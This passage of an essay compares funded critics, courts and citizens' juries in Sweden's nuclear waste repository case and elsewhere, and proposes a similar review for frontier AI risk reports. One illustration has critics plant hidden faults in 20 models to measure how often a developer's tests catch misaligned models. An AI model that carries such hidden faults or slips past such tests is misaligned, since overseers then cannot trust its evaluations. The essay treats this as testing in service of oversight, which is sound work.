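In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*, the managing director accepted that the company had not fully answered the questions about the canister. In 2019 SKB sent the government new experiments and calculations in about 20 reports and scientific publications.

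The regulator then hired outside experts to review SKB's answers. Scully and Hicks (2019) wrote one of the reviews in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*. The regulator also paid two of the plan's best-known critics, Szakálos and his colleague Christofer Leygraf, to write another.

Strömberg and colleagues tested the objections in two ways. First, they examined the chemistry and conditions underground. In an unfavorable hypothetical case, with high sulfide levels and badly eroded clay around every canister, only a handful of the 6,000 canisters failed within a million years. Second, they assumed the critics were right and calculated the consequences. If every canister failed on the day the repository closed, the most exposed people would receive at most about 1 millisievert a year, roughly the dose from natural background radiation.

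That second result is less reassuring than it sounds. The Swedish rules assume a 7.3% chance of harm per sievert, so 1 millisievert a year means a risk of

0.001 × 0.073 = 0.000073,

or 73 times the legal limit of one in a million. The calculation shows that early failure would not be a disaster for the neighbors, but SKB still needs most of the canisters to last. The researchers present it only as an illustration.

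They found no compelling support for the claim that the canisters would fail far earlier than SKB expected. However, they thought the debate had produced useful insights, and they wanted more tests on radiation damage because earlier ones had used pure copper instead of the type in the canisters. In 2011 SKB had asserted that sulfide would form only a porous layer on the copper, which would not lead to pitting. By 2019 its own work suggested that a lot of sulfide could produce a denser layer, which could lead to a form of pitting.

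The council of Östhammar, the municipality that includes Forsmark, could have vetoed the repository but voted for it in October 2020. The government approved it on January 27, 2022. Six environmental associations asked the Supreme Administrative Court (2023) to overturn the government's decision, and lost. The judges noted that scientific objections had led to new analyses but had not changed the conclusions about safety.

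The Land and Environment Court granted the environmental permit in October 2024, and World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository* reported that work could start despite any appeal. MKG appealed to seek a condition on long-term radiation safety (MKG, 2025). The appeals court declined to hear the case, and construction began in 2025. The court's *Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningens delbetänkande Ny kärnkraft* (2025) discusses a permit condition that requires SKB to keep track of new knowledge about final disposal until the repository closes.

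The critics got a public body to decide that the developer's answer was inadequate, which led to new evidence, although they didn't stop the repository or change the metal. If they had been given only a comment form, they could have raised the same objection in 2011 and received a reply citing SKB's existing research. But they had staff who could study that reply, scientists who could dispute it in front of judges, and the right to appeal to a higher court when they lost.

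### Comments without money, and money for hearings

The British system for new reactor designs gives critics much less. Since 2007 regulators have assessed designs before deciding whether a company may build one at a particular site. The company seeking approval publishes most of its safety case online, leaving out commercial secrets and security details. Anyone can send comments or questions, and the company answers them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which judges safety, and the Environment Agency can read these exchanges and use them in their assessments. The Environment Agency also consults the public on its provisional conclusions and responds to the points people raise.

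This costs little and lets outsiders comment while the company can still change the design. But commenters have no budget and see only the public evidence, and nobody rules on whether the company's answer was good enough. There have also been few of them compared with the thousands who may comment on an American impact statement. The process may give an engineer with a narrow question everything they need, but someone who doubts a whole line of argument, as Szakálos did, would soon get stuck.

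The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, has looked at the same problem from the developer's side. Its 2017 report *Communication on the Safety Case for a Deep Geological Repository* collects successes and failures in explaining safety cases to people without technical training. It recommends involving communication specialists from the start and teaching technical experts to explain their work. These steps would help people understand a safety case, but poor explanation did not cause the Swedish court's doubts about the canister.

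Canada pays people to take part in such reviews. Its Impact Assessment Act of 2019 requires the federal assessment agency to run a participant funding program. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has had its own program since 2011. A committee independent of the commission reviews the applications, and nuclear companies fund the program through the fees they pay.

The best-known precedent is Thomas Berger's 1974–77 inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley in northwestern Canada. The inquiry cost about C$5.3 million, of which about C$1.8 million went to Indigenous organizations, environmental groups and others who wanted to take part. When awarding grants, Berger considered whether applicants had a distinct interest that nobody else would represent properly, a record of concern about it, too little money of their own and a clear plan for spending the grant. He advised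 against any pipeline across the northern Yukon and recommended delaying one in the Mackenzie Valley for ten years so that Indigenous land claims could be settled first.

### Juries of ordinary people

Funded groups speak for people who already care about an issue, whereas a citizens' jury brings in people who may never have thought about it. Organizers pick one or two dozen people by lot, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population, and pay them to question witnesses for several days and then write recommendations.

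In 2019 two British juries, each with 18 people, spent five days considering whether an AI system should be more accurate or easier to explain. After hearing the case for each, they strongly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but put more weight on explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A developer that had asked only "Do you want AI to be explainable?" would not have learned that people's preferences depended on how the AI was used.

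In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organized a forum on AI agents for the public in the United States and India. Several technology companies, including Meta, supported it. In the lab's usual design, people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take the survey again. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than with agents handling medical or financial matters, where they wanted safeguards such as human approval.

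Both exercises concerned what people want from AI in general, and neither presented a developer's safety argument to the public with a critic there to dispute it.

### A version for frontier AI

An arrangement like Sweden's could follow the schedule of Anthropic's risk reports. The costs below are invented.

| Part | Task | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four full-time critics | Read the draft report and its confidential evidence, and file numbered objections | $1,000,000 |
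| Experiments | Test those objections, in the company's laboratory or outside it | $1,000,000 |
| Citizens' jury of 24 people | Question the developer and the critics for five days, and say what risk they would accept and why | $224,000 |
| Ruling body with five part-time members | Uphold or reject each objection, with written reasons | $300,000 |

The total is about $2.5 million. This is 0.5% of $500 million, the revenue at which California's SB 53 imposes heavier duties on developers. Several companies could also share the cost.

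An independent committee should choose the critics, since a developer that chose its own would have the same influence over them as it has over reviewers such as METR. The critics could read secret evidence on the company's premises and promise not to reveal it, but they must be free to tell the public whether an objection depends on something secret. The body that rules on objections needs legal authority, so a regulator is the natural choice. In the European Union, that could be the AI Office, which already receives the Model Reports.

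Suppose the critics object to sub-claim 3.4, that Anthropic's tests would probably have exposed a misaligned model. Anthropic replies that the tests would catch 95% of such models. The critics prepare 20 models with hidden faults, and the tests catch 12, or 60%. Someone who began with a 10% suspicion that the real model was misaligned, and who would have accepted Anthropic's figure, would have put the chance after a clean result at

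(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.006, or 0.6%.

With the critics' figure, it is

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 0.043, or about 4%.

The ruling body upholds the objection, and Anthropic has to weaken the claim or produce better evidence. The jury considers whether a 4% chance is acceptable for a model that only staff can use, because that isn't a technical question. Its answer wouldn't bind the company or the regulator, but both would have to respond in writing.

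The ruling body would also have to choose between the Swedish court's approach and the regulator's. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't get them back, so it should have to answer serious objections first, as the court required. If it plans to give the model to 50 employees and then to 500, the regulator's approach of checking again at each stage may be enough, as long as someone can stop the next stage.

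### Objections

Paying critics could make them avoid upsetting whoever renews the grant, or give them a reason to keep a dispute alive. In Sweden, the problem was instead that the funding ended. MKG had kept opposing the repository, but the government elected in 2022 ended support for environmental groups, which, by MKG's account, only the nuclear industry wanted. MKG closed its office at the end of 2023, ten months before the court granted the permit, and volunteers had to handle the appeal. A levy fixed in law for several years would be safer than an annual grant.

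It is fair to complain about delay, and some opponents welcome the delay itself. The campaigners at nonuclear.se (2018) called the court's advice a victory because it would hold up the industry for at least a year. The permit came more than 13 years after the application, and four of those years fell between the court's advice and the government's approval. The critics weren't responsible for all four, since 2018 was an election year and the environment minister had ruled out a decision before 2019. The court's *Delbetänkandet Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2025) attributes the length of the whole process to the project's size and novelty, not to the procedure, though the court is hardly neutral about its own procedure.

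Swedish politicians have since created a faster route. Under a law published in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the country's statute book, a company can ask the government directly to approve a nuclear facility. The parliamentary committee report *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* explains that this replaces the review for which the court held its hearings in 2017. Companies can still choose the old route. An AI company couldn't wait four years for a ruling either. The body should have a deadline of perhaps six weeks, and if it misses it, the company should be able to proceed with the objection marked as unresolved.

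Scientists may worry about false balance, where a fringe view gets the same standing as a well-supported one. A jury that hears one expert from each side may think the field is evenly split. The Swedish court mostly avoided this by asking how much each objection would weaken the safety case if it were true, rather than which side had the better experts. It dismissed several doubts about the rock because they would hardly have changed the result. The critics' panel could use the same test. Jurors should also hear from a neutral person who can tell them how many specialists hold each view.

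Deciding who should have a seat is harder. Sweden gave the neighbors of its nuclear waste repository a veto, though the people most at risk may live thousands of years from now. A frontier model has users everywhere and could harm people who have never used it. A small jury can easily leave some of them out. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a jury of 24 people drawn purely by lot will have no member from that group about 29% of the time (0.95<sup>24</sup>). Organizers can reserve places, but they have to decide which groups should get them. Berger's questions would help because they let a group make its own case for inclusion.

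Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, raised a more basic objection after an inquiry in the same county. In 1977 a judge, Roger Parker, spent 100 days hearing arguments about a proposed plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel at Windscale, now called Sellafield. Objectors could cross-examine the company's experts, but the government gave them no money. Parker recommended the plant, and Parliament approved it in 1978.

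Wynne had taken part on the objectors' side. In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), he argued that the inquiry had worked as a kind of ceremony, which made a political choice look like the neutral result of a fair hearing. Many objectors doubted whether the nuclear industry could be trusted, or whether Britain should commit itself to plutonium at all. Parker treated the dispute as a search for facts, so he turned these doubts into factual claims and judged most of them wrong.

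Sweden did better in some ways, because the court said no to part of the application and the municipality could have refused the whole plan. But by then SKB had spent more than 30 years on a single method. When the environmental associations complained that SKB had barely described the alternatives, the Supreme Administrative Court replied that there were no realistic ones, since other methods needed more research before anyone could test them. This was true, partly because SKB had concentrated on one method for so long.

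An AI company could do the same thing much faster. If it invites critics to question the safety report only after training a model and building its products around it, they can change little more than the report's wording. Before anyone spends five days on a jury, the company should state in writing which decisions are still open and what finding would change them. If it has already decided to use the model, it should say so and ask only about the conditions of use.
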